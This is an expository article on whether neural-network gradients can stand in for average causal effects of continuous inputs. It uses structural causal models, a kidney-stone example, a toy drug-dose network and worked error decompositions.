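# Gradients as stand-ins for average causal effects over continuous inputs

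## What is an average causal effect, and what does a gradient measure?

In machine learning, an attribution is a score for how much one input contributed to a model's output. If a neural network predicts a patient's response to a drug from dose, age and weight, each prediction gets three scores, one for each input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) mention dozens of methods for computing these scores over the last decade. Many of the methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes by a tiny amount. Gradients are easy to compute because the software that trains neural networks already includes the code to calculate them.

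*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) calls the question of how much an input affects an output "inherently causal". A standard measure for such questions in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, is the average causal effect (ACE). Its textbook definition compares two conditions, such as treatment and no treatment. When the cause can take any value on a scale, researchers sometimes use a gradient instead. Whether that works depends on how the two quantities are defined.

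### Causes, interventions and kidney stones

The definition of the ACE rests on a structural causal model (SCM). Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, define an SCM as a list of assignments, one per variable. Each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. One of the book's examples has three lines:

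- X₁ := N₁
- Y := X₁ + N₂
- X₂ := Y + N₃

The sign := marks a one-way assignment. Y takes its value from X₁, and X₂ takes its value from Y.

An intervention, written do(X₂ = a), replaces the line for X₂ with X₂ := a and leaves the other lines unchanged. In this model the intervention has no effect on Y, however large a is, because X₂ does not appear in the line for Y. Yet X₂ is the better predictor of Y, since N₃ has a tenth of the variance of N₂. If we select the cases where X₂ happens to be high, Y will be high too. Statisticians call this conditioning, and it differs from intervening.

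The difference can reverse a medical recommendation. Peters and colleagues work through a well-known data set of 700 kidney-stone patients. Half had open surgery, and the other half had a procedure that removes the stone through a small puncture. The recovery rates were:

| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) | 78% (273 of 350) |
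| Puncture | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) | 83% (289 of 350) |

Surgery has a higher recovery rate for both small and large stones but a lower rate overall, because surgeons treated more of the hard cases. Of their 350 patients, 263 had large stones, compared with 80 of the 350 in the other group. Stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the chance of recovery.

A patient who has to choose wants to know what would happen if everybody had surgery, and what would happen if everybody had the puncture. In the SCM, do(treatment = surgery) cuts the link from stone size to treatment and leaves the rest alone. The recovery rate under that intervention is therefore an average of the two surgery rates, weighted by how common small and large stones are among all 700 patients (357 and 343):

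- surgery: 0.93 × 357/700 + 0.73 × 343/700 ≈ 0.832
- puncture: 0.87 × 357/700 + 0.69 × 343/700 ≈ 0.782

For a cause with two values, the ACE is the difference between two such means, E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]. Here it is 0.832 − 0.782, or 5 percentage points in favour of surgery. Conditioning on treatment alone gives 0.78 − 0.83, or 5 points against surgery. The ACE calculation assumes that stone size is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. Peters and colleagues point out that the difference between the treatments is not statistically significant at the 5% level in a sample of this size, so the example is more useful for illustrating the method than for choosing a treatment.

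You can't tell much about any one person from an average. The same book has a table of 200 invented patients of an eye doctor, whose treatment cures 198 of them and blinds the other two. Without treatment, the 198 would be blind and the two would see. If blindness counts as 1 and sight as 0, the individual causal effect of the treatment is −1 for the 198 and +1 for the two. The ACE is the mean of these, −0.98. A real doctor could never fill in such a table, because each patient either gets the treatment or does not, so the doctor sees only one of the two outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

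### A network as a causal model

That problem doesn't arise with a trained network, because anyone who has the network can run it on a case, change one input, and run it again on the same case.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues formalize the causal reading of feedforward networks, in which signals pass from an input layer through hidden layers to an output without loops. Each neuron computes its value from the neurons in the previous layer, and that rule serves as its structural assignment. The inputs get their values from outside the network. Substituting each hidden layer's formulas into the next eliminates the hidden neurons and leaves a single assignment for the output, y := f(x₁, …, xₖ), with the inputs as its direct causes.

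In this setup, the inputs do not cause one another, though a hidden common cause may make them correlated. Pixels are the standard example. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to look alike because they show the same object, but painting over one patch does not change the patch beside it.

Now let x be the input under study and Z all the others. The interventional expectation is

m(a) = E[f(a, Z)],

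the mean output when someone sets x to a and the other inputs vary as they usually do. To estimate it from n records, one writes a in place of x in every record, runs the network on all n of them and averages the outputs. Statisticians had this average before anyone applied it to neural networks, under the name of partial dependence; the benchmark study *Random forest versus logistic regression* gives the same formula.

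It matters that Z keeps its usual distribution rather than the one it has among cases where x happens to equal a. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show why with a model that copies the first of its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they always agree. The mean output is 1 conditional on x₂ = 1 and 0 conditional on x₂ = 0, so x₂ seems to determine the output, although the model never uses it. The mean output is 1/2 under both do(x₂ = 1) and do(x₂ = 0), which correctly shows that x₂ has no effect.

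The formula needs more care when one input causes another. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model whose inputs include both a gene and a transcription factor, a protein that regulates how active the gene is. Intervening on the factor would also change the gene's activity, and m(a) has to include that change. Holding the gene's activity at its old value instead gives what *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) calls the natural direct effect, as opposed to the total effect. The two effects are equal when the inputs do not cause one another.

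### The average causal effect of a continuous input

For a treatment that a patient either gets or does not get, the average causal effect (ACE) is the difference between two interventional means. A dose has an interventional mean m(a) for every value a. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the ACE of setting x to a as m(a) minus a baseline, which can be m(b) for some reference value b or, by default, the average of m over the whole range of the input.

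Take a made-up network whose inputs are a drug dose x, between 0 and 3 milligrams, and a patient trait z, which is 1 in half of the patients and 3 in the rest. Its output is the predicted fall in blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg):

f(x, z) = z·x².

Averaging over the trait gives m(a) = (1·a² + 3·a²)/2 = 2a², so m is 2 at a dose of 1 mg. If the baseline is no drug, where m is 0, the ACE of that dose is +2 mmHg. If the baseline is the average of m over doses from 0 to 3 mg, which is 6, the ACE of the same dose is −4 mmHg. Both values are correct, because 1 mg has more effect than no drug but less than doses in that range have on average. An ACE is therefore incomplete unless its baseline is stated.

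### From the individual effect to the gradient

The individual causal effect on the output is the difference between two runs of the network on a single case, f(a, z) − f(x, z), where x and z are that case's actual values. For a patient with z = 1 on 1 mg, raising the dose to 3 mg increases the output by 9 − 1 = 8 mmHg. For a patient with z = 3, the same change increases it by 27 − 3 = 24 mmHg.

Now make the change small. If the first patient's dose goes from 1 to 1 + ε, the individual effect is

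(1 + ε)² − 1 = 2ε + ε².

As ε shrinks, the effect itself shrinks to nothing. Divided by ε, though, it becomes 2 + ε. That is 2.1 for a change of 0.1 mg and 2.01 for a change of 0.01 mg, and in the limit it is 2. This limit is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x at that patient, the pointwise gradient. In general,

∂f/∂x = lim (ε → 0) of [f(x + ε, z) − f(x, z)] / ε,

and the numerator is an individual causal effect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues spell out the identity for the inputs of a network, on the condition that these do not cause one another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same step for single neurons. So the pointwise gradient does have a causal meaning. It is the individual effect of an extremely small intervention, per unit of change, for one case.

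The ACE describes the effect of a change of definite size, averaged over all cases. A third quantity, the average slope m′(a), is the derivative of the curve m. Like the ACE, it averages over the population, but like the gradient, it describes the effect of a tiny change. Peters and colleagues suggest using this derivative for continuous causes. For the drug network, it is 4a.

| Quantity | Describes | Value in the example | Unit |
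|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effect, 1 to 3 mg | one patient | 8 or 24 | mmHg |
| Pointwise gradient at 1 mg | one patient | 2 or 6 | mmHg per mg |
| Average slope m′(1) | all patients | 4 | mmHg per mg |
| Difference m(3) − m(1) | all patients | 16 | mmHg |

The last column is enough to show that a slope can't directly replace a difference, because a slope is a rate and a difference is an amount. Multiplying the slope by a step gives an amount. Here the step is 2 mg, and 4 × 2 gives 8 mmHg, but the true difference is 16 mmHg because the curve gets steeper over the step. The slope times the step equals the true difference for every step only when the prediction is linear. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) notes that derivatives are easy to misread because interpreting one requires a step size, even though computing one does not.

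The word "gradient" can also refer either to one case or to an average over all cases. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write of the gradient of the interventional expectation, which is m′(a), but then object that gradients depend on the values of the other inputs. That objection applies to the pointwise gradient, which is 2 for one patient in the example and 6 for another, but not to m′(a), which is already averaged over the other inputs. It therefore helps to specify which gradient is meant. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly ask researchers who study the insides of language models to name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. They also distinguish the average effect of an intervention over a set of prompts from its effect on one prompt.

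### The output and the world

All four quantities in the table describe the model f, which can be a poor guide to whether the drug lowers anybody's blood pressure. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the old example of ice cream and drownings. In a model fitted to such data, raising the input for ice cream sales raises the predicted number of drownings, but closing the ice cream stands would not prevent any actual drownings.

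Writers on attribution disagree about whether to call the effect on the output causal. Sarpong and Commey class all gradient-based methods as associational, and hold that they become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Janzing and colleagues regard the inputs of an algorithm as the causes of its output, however the real features outside the computer are related. Much of the disagreement is about what "feature" means. Janzing and colleagues are right if it means the number fed into the program, since anyone can change that number and watch the output, but Sarpong and Commey's caution is warranted if it means the patient's actual dose.

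The kidney stone example shows that the two questions can have different answers. Suppose one network predicts recovery from treatment and stone size, another predicts it from treatment alone, and both reproduce the recovery rates in their data exactly. Switching the treatment input from puncture to surgery raises the first network's mean output from 0.782 to 0.832, but lowers the second's from 0.83 to 0.78. Each change is the true ACE of the treatment input on that network's output. Only the first is also the effect on patients, and we could not tell which one is by inspecting the networks alone.

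## Why use a derivative when the cause is continuous?

The kidney stone patients had two treatments, so there was only one comparison to make, and the effect was 5 percentage points. When a dose can be anywhere between 0 and 3 mg, there is no obvious pair to compare. One could compare 0 with 3 mg, 1 with 2 mg, or 1.0 with 1.1 mg, and the effects will usually differ. Anyone who wants to report a single number has to decide what it should describe.

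Zhang (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect*, warns that the common practice of calling every dose above a threshold "high" discards information and makes the result harder to interpret. For the drug network in the last section, a threshold of 1.5 mg would put 1.6 mg and 3 mg in the same group, although the mean predicted falls in blood pressure at those doses are 5 and 18 mmHg.

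One could instead report the whole curve m(a), called the dose-response curve. This keeps all the information about the mean, but comparing fifty inputs by their curves is awkward. Estimating a curve without assuming its shape is also statistically demanding, as Yu (2026) notes in *Identification and Estimation of Optimal Continuous Treatment Effects*. A derivative is a compromise between comparing two doses and reporting the whole curve. It gives the effect per unit of dose, so one need not choose a pair of doses or a baseline.

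### The derivative in the textbook

Peters and colleagues take up the problem in a short example about linear systems. They start from the distribution of the outcome Y after the intervention do(X := x), and there is one such distribution for every x. "As a first approximation", they look only at its mean, and then they differentiate the mean with respect to x:

∂/∂x E[Y | do(X := x)].

This is the average slope m′(x). Taking the mean drops the spread of outcomes, and differentiating drops the overall level. In the example, "first approximation" therefore means summarising a whole family of distributions, rather than estimating the difference between two particular doses.

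The book adds that this derivative generally still depends on x. For the drug network it is 4x, which is 4 mmHg per mg at a dose of 1 mg and 12 mmHg per mg at 3 mg. The derivative therefore gives one number per dose instead of one per pair of doses, which is still too many.

Linear Gaussian systems are the exception. In these, every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise. Let Z be a set of variables that is sufficient for adjustment, as stone size was for the kidney patients. The mean of Y among cases with X = x and Z = z then has the form ax + bz (with several variables in Z, bz is a weighted sum). Averaging over the usual distribution of Z gives

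m(x) = ax + b·E[Z].

The second term does not contain x, so m′(x) = a everywhere. A step of size s therefore changes the mean outcome by a·s wherever the step starts, and the single number a describes the effect at every x. *Elements of Causal Inference* uses this property. The earlier *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) also relies on it, since for jointly Gaussian variables the effect of an intervention is a regression coefficient that does not depend on the value to which the cause is set.

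If we know the equations, we can find a by multiplying the coefficients along the directed path from X to Y. If there is no such path, a is 0, and if there are several, a formula that Sewall Wright published in 1934 combines them. If we have only data, we can regress Y on X and Z and take the coefficient of X as a.

### A worked example

The book includes a short program that compares the two methods on an invented system of nine variables. Six of them matter here:

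- C := N₁
- A := 0.8·N₂
- K := A + 0.1·N₃
- X := C − 2A + 0.2·N₄
- D := −2X + 0.5·N₅
- Y := 2K − D + 0.2·N₆

Each N is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. X affects Y only through D, so the true effect is (−2)·(−1) = 2. But A is a common cause of X and Y, because a high A lowers X and, through K, raises Y. The program draws 100 records and runs three regressions without using the true coefficients.

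| Y regressed on | Coefficient of X |
|---|---|
| X alone | 1.28 |
| X and K | 2.07 |
| X, K, C and F | 1.90 |

The variable F in the last row is a by-product of X with no effect on Y (F := 3X + 0.8·N₇).

More data would not fix the first estimate. Given the coefficients, X has a variance of 1 + 4·0.64 + 0.04 = 3.60, and its covariance with Y is 2·3.60 − 2·1.28 = 4.64. With unlimited records, the slope would settle at 4.64/3.60 ≈ 1.29. Adding K to the regression removes the bias because A influences Y through K.

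The other two estimates differ from the true value only because of sampling error. The last one is the less reliable of the two because K, C and F together predict X so well that little independent variation in X remains. Its standard error is about 0.28, compared with 0.05 when K is the only added variable.

So a derivative can summarize the effect perfectly even when a fitted slope estimates that derivative poorly. A neural network trained to predict Y from X alone would also learn a slope near 1.29.

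### From the textbook to neural networks

In 2019, two years after the book came out, Chattopadhyay and colleagues cited it in their paper on attribution to support the remark that people sometimes use the gradient of the interventional expectation to approximate the ACE when the domain is continuous. The book supports a connection, since its index lists the page with the derivative under "average causal effect". But Peters and colleagues offer the derivative as a summary to use in place of a difference, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat it as an estimate of one.

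In the next sentence, Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that gradients "suffer from sensitivity" and give effects biased by other input features. For the reasons, they refer to an earlier part of their paper, which is about a network's gradient at one particular input. Sensitivity is a requirement for attribution methods, and gradients violate it in flat regions of a network, where they are zero even for inputs that matter. The bias is easiest to see in an example from the paper's appendix, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. Each input's gradient is the value of the other input, so at the point (5, 1000) the partial derivative is 1000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂.

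As the last section noted, the charge of bias does not apply to the average slope. For this function, if neither input causes the other, the textbook's formula gives E[x₂] for the first input, which is the same number for every case. The textbook's example is about variables in a system under study, and its index has no entry for gradients, attribution or neural networks.

The complaint about flat regions also applies in part to average curves, which can be flat where the curves for individual cases are all flat or where their slopes cancel.

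*Contrastive ACE* (2021) again criticises gradient methods, along with perturbation methods, as estimates of individual causal effects that give a biased measure of importance. But in the same year, Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, including Vineeth Balasubramanian, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, used the averaged gradient in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*. They wanted to train networks whose inputs have the effects that experts expect, for example that a heavier car gets worse mileage. They prove that the derivative of a network's average effect equals the partial derivative of its output, averaged over the other inputs. Their training method penalises the network when its gradients differ from the slope of the expected curve.

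There are three reasons to match slopes instead of effects. Experts often know the shape of a relationship but not its level. Slopes also take less computation, because the interventional expectation has no closed form. Finally, slopes don't require choosing a baseline.

To check the result, Kancheti and colleagues computed average effect curves with the 2019 method. They reported figures for nine inputs from three real data sets, on reoffending, car mileage and Boston house prices. The root-mean-square distance from the expected curve fell for all nine inputs, including from 1.78 to 0.25 for car weight. A second measure of distance between curves fell for seven inputs and rose for two. Accuracy dropped by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points.

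So controlling the gradients did bring the average effects into line, but this was an easy test for gradients because the penalty applies at every training case and pushes them all towards the same slope. When all cases have the same slope, the pointwise gradient equals the average slope.

### The statistical case for derivatives

Statisticians and economists have reasons of their own for using derivatives, which have nothing to do with neural networks. Rothenhäusler and Yu (2019), in *Incremental Causal Effects*, start from questions such as how a slightly higher tax would affect private spending. A government that asks this is not planning to make everybody pay the same amount. It wants to know what happens if everybody pays a little more than they do now. If T is the treatment a person actually has, and Y(t) is the outcome that person would have at treatment t, the quantity of interest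 is

E[Y′(T)] = lim (δ → 0) of E[Y(T + δ) − Y(T)] / δ.

This is the average derivative effect. Zhang lists several other names for it, including incremental effect, average partial effect and average causal derivative.

The last of these names can be confusing, because *Local Causal Effects with Continuous Exposures* (Bong and Lee, 2023) defines an "average causal derivative effect" as a different quantity, E[Y′(t₀)] for a chosen level t₀. It describes an intervention that first brings the whole population to t₀ and then changes the level slightly. Bong and Lee prove that it equals the derivative of the dose-response curve at t₀, which is the textbook's formula, m′(t₀).

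The drug network shows how much the two averages can differ. Its output is z·x², so a patient's derivative is 2zx. If doctors give about 1 mg to the patients with z = 3 and about 3 mg to those with z = 1, the derivative is about 6 mmHg per mg in both groups, and so is the average derivative effect. The average slope m′ is 4 at 1 mg and 12 at 3 mg, with a mean of 8 over the doses in use. The two averages would agree if the dose were unrelated to the trait z.

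The same example explains much of the appeal of the average derivative effect. No patient with z = 3 took anything close to 3 mg, so records of real patients could not reveal m(3), which depends on how those patients would respond to that dose. But doses vary a little within each group, and this is enough to estimate a slope around the usual dose. Statisticians call the relevant condition overlap, and the two quantities need different versions of it:

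| | E[Y′(T)], average derivative effect | E[Y′(t₀)], average causal derivative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Everyone moves slightly from their current level | Everyone goes to t₀, then moves slightly |
| Overlap | Local: if a kind of person receives some level, that kind also receives slightly different levels | Strict: every kind of person has some chance of receiving every level |
| Confounding | Near each observed level, unmeasured traits may influence the treatment or the mean outcome, but not both | People with the same measured traits whose level is near t₀ are representative of everyone with those traits |

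Both also require that outcomes change smoothly with the treatment and that one person's treatment not affect another person's outcome. Rothenhäusler and Yu show that the local conditions identify the average derivative effect, so unlimited data would determine it, but they generally do not identify the difference E[Y(t)] − E[Y(t′)] between two fixed levels. The weaker overlap requirement is an argument only for the average derivative effect. The textbook's derivative at a fixed x describes how everybody would respond at x, so it needs the strict version.

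The response of everybody at x is sometimes not of interest. *Parameterising the effect of a continuous treatment using average derivative effects* (Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt, 2021) gives the example of an adult dose that would be unsafe for children. A curve that includes children at that dose describes a policy that nobody would adopt.

A derivative can also be easier to estimate precisely than the difference in average outcomes between two treatment levels, t and t′. Rothenhäusler and Yu prove this for a regression that contains the right terms, when the treatment is normally distributed with constant variance among people with the same covariates. In large samples, the estimated derivative is at least as precise as the estimated difference per unit of treatment, meaning that its squared error is at most 1/(t − t′)² times that of the estimated difference. They also describe situations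 in which the difference is easier to estimate.

Using the derivative also has drawbacks. Zhang points out that positive and negative derivatives can cancel. If a drug helps up to 1.5 mg and harms beyond that, its average derivative effect may be near zero even though the dose matters a lot. Yu's 2026 paper explains that the traditional estimators depend on how the density of doses changes with dose, which is hard to estimate and unstable where few people received a dose. Hines and colleagues say that average derivative effects are rarely used in practice for reasons like this, and both papers develop weighted versions that avoid the problem.

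Methods that don't use a derivative can also avoid assuming strict overlap. Schindl, Shen and Kennedy (2024), in *Incremental effects for continuous exposures*, multiply the density of each dose a by e^(δa) and rescale it. For positive δ, this makes higher doses more common without giving anyone a dose that similar people never receive.

A trained network is a known function, so software can compute the derivative of its output exactly instead of estimating it.

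### What the computation costs

The naive way to get a gradient is to change each input slightly and run the function again, which takes n + 1 runs for n inputs. The result is also inexact, because small steps increase the rounding error and large steps increase the approximation error, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains in a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation.

Backpropagation avoids both problems. It runs the network forward once, stores the intermediate values, and then applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs, which gives the derivatives for all inputs together. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that, for a single output, this takes less than six times as much computation as running the function, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. The drawback is memory use, which in the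 worst case grows with the number of operations in the function.

Computing m(a) directly takes one forward run per record for each value of each input. Consider a network that classifies images of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, with 60,000 training images and 10 values to try for each pixel:

| Quantity | Passes through the network |
|---|---|
| Pointwise gradient, one image, all pixels | 1 backward |
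| Average derivative effect, all pixels | 60,000 backward |
| m(a), all pixels, 10 values each | 470 million forward |
| m′(a), all pixels, 10 values each | 470 million backward |

A random sample of 1,000 images would cut the third row to 7.8 million runs but add some sampling error. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead approximate m(a) from the network's behaviour around the average input. This requires the matrix of second derivatives, which takes about one backward pass per input, or 784 for each pixel and value. They then replaced the matrix with a few forward runs. On a network with four hidden layers for recognising handwritten digits, this reduced the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds. For 784 pixels with 10 values each, the total would be about five minutes instead of six and a half hours.

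The last row of the table matters most for using gradients in place of average effects. To get the average slope at a chosen value a, one has to set the input to a in every record before differentiating, and repeat this for each input. This takes more compute than m(a) itself, since a backward pass takes more compute than a forward one. Backpropagation efficiently computes the pointwise gradient and its average over the data, but neither is the derivative in the textbook.

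## When does a gradient give the right causal effect?

We can compute an average causal effect from pointwise gradients by averaging them over the other inputs, then integrating these averages over the whole change in the studied input. Either step can fail, but we can say exactly when both work for a known model f whose inputs do not cause one another.

### Averaging the gradients

The interventional expectation is m(a) = E[f(a, Z)], where Z stands for all the other inputs. Its derivative m′(a) is the limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of

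(E[f(a + ε, Z)] − E[f(a, Z)]) / ε = E[(f(a + ε, Z) − f(a, Z)) / ε].

The two sides are equal because a difference between averages is the average of the differences. For any single case, the fraction inside the brackets on the right tends to the pointwise gradient at x = a. If the average of the fractions also tends to the average of the gradients, then

m′(a) = E[∂f/∂x (a, Z)].

Kancheti and colleagues base their training method on this equation. In the drug network, f(x, z) = z·x², the gradient at dose a is 2a for half of the patients and 6a for the other half. The average is 4a, which is the derivative of m(a) = 2a².

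The average gradient at x = a gives the right causal effect if the derivative and the expectation can be exchanged. This exchange can fail when the change in output divided by the change in x is enormous for a few cases. It is safe under two conditions. The gradient at x = a must exist for all cases, except perhaps a set with probability zero. And f must be Lipschitz in x, meaning that a change of ε in x never changes the output by more than L·ε. L may differ between cases as long as its mean is finite. Rothenhäusler and Yu make a slightly stronger assumption, that each person's outcome has a continuous and bounded derivative.

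Most modern networks meet the Lipschitz condition. A neuron with the popular ReLU activation, for example, outputs max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A feedforward network of such neurons is continuous and has finitely many linear pieces, so the slope of the steepest piece can serve as L. The gradient does not exist at the kinks where pieces meet. But for any one case, the output has only finitely many kinks as x varies, so a value of a picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them. The equation for m′(a) therefore holds at almost every a. The exceptions are values at which a sizeable share of cases have a kink. In f = max(0, x) + z, for example, every case has a kink at x = 0, so m has one there too.

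When the kinks are spread out, averaging smooths them away. Take f = max(0, x + z), where z has a standard normal distribution. Each case has a gradient of 0 or 1, so the average slope is the share of cases with a gradient of 1. This share rises smoothly from 50% at x = 0 to 84% at x = 1. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) proves the corresponding result for the parameters of a ReLU network. It also notes that the result does not extend to second derivatives. These are zero on every linear piece, so their average is zero, even though m curves in this example.

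### Outputs that jump

Now replace the kink with a jump. Let f = 1 if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0, and f = 0 otherwise. The gradient is zero for every case except those exactly on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, where it does not exist. Yet the interventional expectation is the probability that X₂ exceeds −a, and its slope is

m′(a) = p(−a),

where p is the probability density of X₂. If X₂ has a standard normal distribution, the average slope at 0 is about 0.40. Raising x₁ from −1 to 1 increases the mean output from 0.16 to 0.84. An average of gradients would put both the slope and the effect at zero, however many cases went into it.

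Raising x₁ from 0 to 0.01 changes the output in only about 0.4% of cases, but in each of these the fraction is 1/0.01 = 100, so the average is about 0.4. With a step of 0.001, a tenth as many cases change and the fraction is ten times as large, so the average is still about 0.4. Each case's gradient is zero because its output stops changing once the step is small enough, but at every step size some cases still change, which keeps the average at about 0.4.

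Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use nearly the same function to explain a problem with physics simulators that supply gradients for training robots. Contact between objects can make the outcome of a simulation jump. They note that all the sampled gradients of the threshold function are zero, so their variance is also zero, and someone who looked only at the gradients would think the estimate was very precise.

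Ordinary decision trees fail differently because they split on one input at a time, for example on whether the dose is above 1.5 mg, which makes m a step function. Its slope is zero except at the splits, so the average gradient is correctly zero, but the slope is useless for working out the effect of a larger change. For this reason, *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* recommends forward differences, f(x + h, z) − f(x, z), which include a jump whenever h is large enough to cross a split.

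Recovering the slope of a threshold model is possible but takes more than gradients. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had to do this in *Jumping Ahead* to train sparse autoencoders, which describe a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few active features from a large set. In their design, each feature has a threshold below which it counts as inactive. A tiny shift of the threshold leaves the training loss on a given input unchanged, so the gradient is zero. But the expected loss does change, at a rate that depends on the density of cases right at the threshold. They estimate this rate from the cases in a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

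For the function f above, counting the cases in a window and dividing by its width gives exactly (m(a + h) − m(a − h)) / 2h, so the repair amounts to comparing two interventions.

Even when the jump is made continuous, the average gradient in a finite sample can be far from the true average slope. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, discuss the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), which is smooth but very steep when T is small. With x₁ + x₂ as the input and T = 0.001, the derivative and expectation can be exchanged again. But at x₁ = 0, almost all of the average slope of 0.4 comes from the 0.56% of cases with x₂ within 0.007 of zero. A sample of 100 records has a 57% chance of containing none of these cases, and its average gradient will then be close to zero.

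### Adding up the slopes

The average effect of changing x from a to b is the sum of the average slopes along the way:

m(b) − m(a) = ∫ m′(t) dt, from t = a to t = b.

For the drug network, integrating the slope 4t from 1 to 3 mg gives 18 − 2 = 16 mmHg, the correct effect. Multiplying the slope at the starting dose by the step gave only 8 mmHg.

The formula requires m to be continuous, but continuity alone is not enough. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, mention the Cantor function, a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Neural networks are unlikely to produce this curve, and Lipschitz functions, including ReLU networks, always satisfy the formula.

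Finding m′ at many values takes a lot of computation, as the last section showed. *DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) uses a method that takes less and leaves the records unchanged. It computes the gradients once, sorts the records into bins by the value of x, averages the gradients in each bin, multiplies each average by the bin's width and adds up the results. If x is independent of the other inputs, the sum estimates the same difference m(b) − m(a).

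If the inputs are dependent, the answers can differ, as a toy example in the same paper shows. The two inputs are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The output is 1 − x₁ − x₂ when the inputs add up to at most 1, and 0 otherwise. All records with x₁ above 0.5 have a gradient of zero, so the accumulated effect of going from 0.5 to 1 is zero. But m(a) = (1 − a)²/2 falls from 0.125 to 0 over the same range.

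Gkolemis and colleagues consider m misleading here because it relies on combinations such as (0.6, 0.1) that never occur in the data. That's a good reason not to use m to describe how the model behaves on realistic inputs. But it doesn't make m wrong about the effects of interventions on the network, which the ACE measures, because the network still outputs 0.3 when given (0.6, 0.1).

### Two sources of error

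In practice, people often skip both steps. They take the gradient g = ∂f/∂x at one case, multiply it by the change h and treat the product as the effect. As an estimate of the average effect, g·h has the error

g·h − [m(x + h) − m(x)].

Adding and subtracting m′(x)·h splits this into two parts:

- **interaction error:** (g − m′(x))·h
- **curvature error:** m′(x)·h − [m(x + h) − m(x)]

The interaction error arises because the slope for this case differs from the average slope, and the curvature error because the average slope changes over the step. If m has a second derivative, Taylor's theorem gives the curvature error as −½·m″(t)·h² for some t between x and x + h.

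For example, let f = x₁² + x₁·x₂, let the mean of X₂ be 2, and take the case (1, 5). We want the average effect of raising x₁ from 1 to 3.

1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 2x₁ + x₂, which is 7 for this case. The estimate is 7 × 2 = 14.
2. The interventional expectation is m(a) = a² + 2a. The true average effect is m(3) − m(1) = 15 − 3 = 12.
3. The average slope is m′(a) = 2a + 2, which is 4 at a = 1. The interaction error is (7 − 4) × 2 = +6.
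4. The curvature error is 4 × 2 − 12 = −4.

The total error is only +2 because the two parts partly cancel. Changing the size of the step shows how little this agreement means:

| Change in x₁ | Gradient estimate | True average effect | Interaction error | Curvature error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.7 | 0.41 | +0.3 | −0.01 |
| +2 | 14 | 12 | +6 | −4 |
| +3 | 21 | 21 | +9 | −9 |
| +6 | 42 | 60 | +18 | −36 |

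For a change of 3, the estimate is exactly right, but only by coincidence. For the smallest change, it is 71% too high, even though one would expect a gradient to work best for small changes. Shrinking the step makes the curvature error negligible, but the interaction error shrinks only in proportion to the effect. In another case, (1, −1), both errors are negative, and the estimate for a change of 2 is 2 instead of 12.

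If we set x₁ to 1 in every record and average the gradients, the interaction errors cancel, because the average of g is m′(1). But the curvature error for a change of 2 stays at −4 however many records we use.

The individual effect for the case (1, 5) is f(3, 5) − f(1, 5) = 24 − 6 = 18. So the gradient estimate is 4 too low, and the individual effect is 6 above the average. Writers on attribution disagree about whether that difference of 6 should count as an error.

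Going through the individual effect gives the same two numbers because the curvature in x₁ is the same for every value of x₂. In the drug network, the curvature varies between patients. For a patient with z = 3 who goes from 1 to 3 mg, the gradient estimate is 12 mmHg and the average effect is 16. The interaction error is +4 and the curvature error is −8 if we measure them on the average curve. On the patient's own curve, which rises by 24, the interaction error is +8 and the curvature error is −12. The total is −4 either way, but the split depends on the curve, so anyone who reports the two errors separately should say which curve they used.

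Some models and changes are free of one error or both:

| Model or change | Interaction error | Curvature error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: f = c·x + d·z | none | none |
| Additive: f = u(x) + v(z) | none | remains |
| Linear in x only: f = u(z)·x + v(z) | remains | none |
| Any smooth model, very small change | remains in proportion to the effect | negligible |

Only additive models have no interaction error. If the gradient equals m′(x) for every case and every x, then f(x, z) and m(x) can differ only by a term that does not contain x, so f is additive. The curvature error, however, can be zero even in a model that is far from linear. For example, if f = z·x² and z is equally often 1 and −1, the curves of individual cases bend in opposite directions and m is flat.

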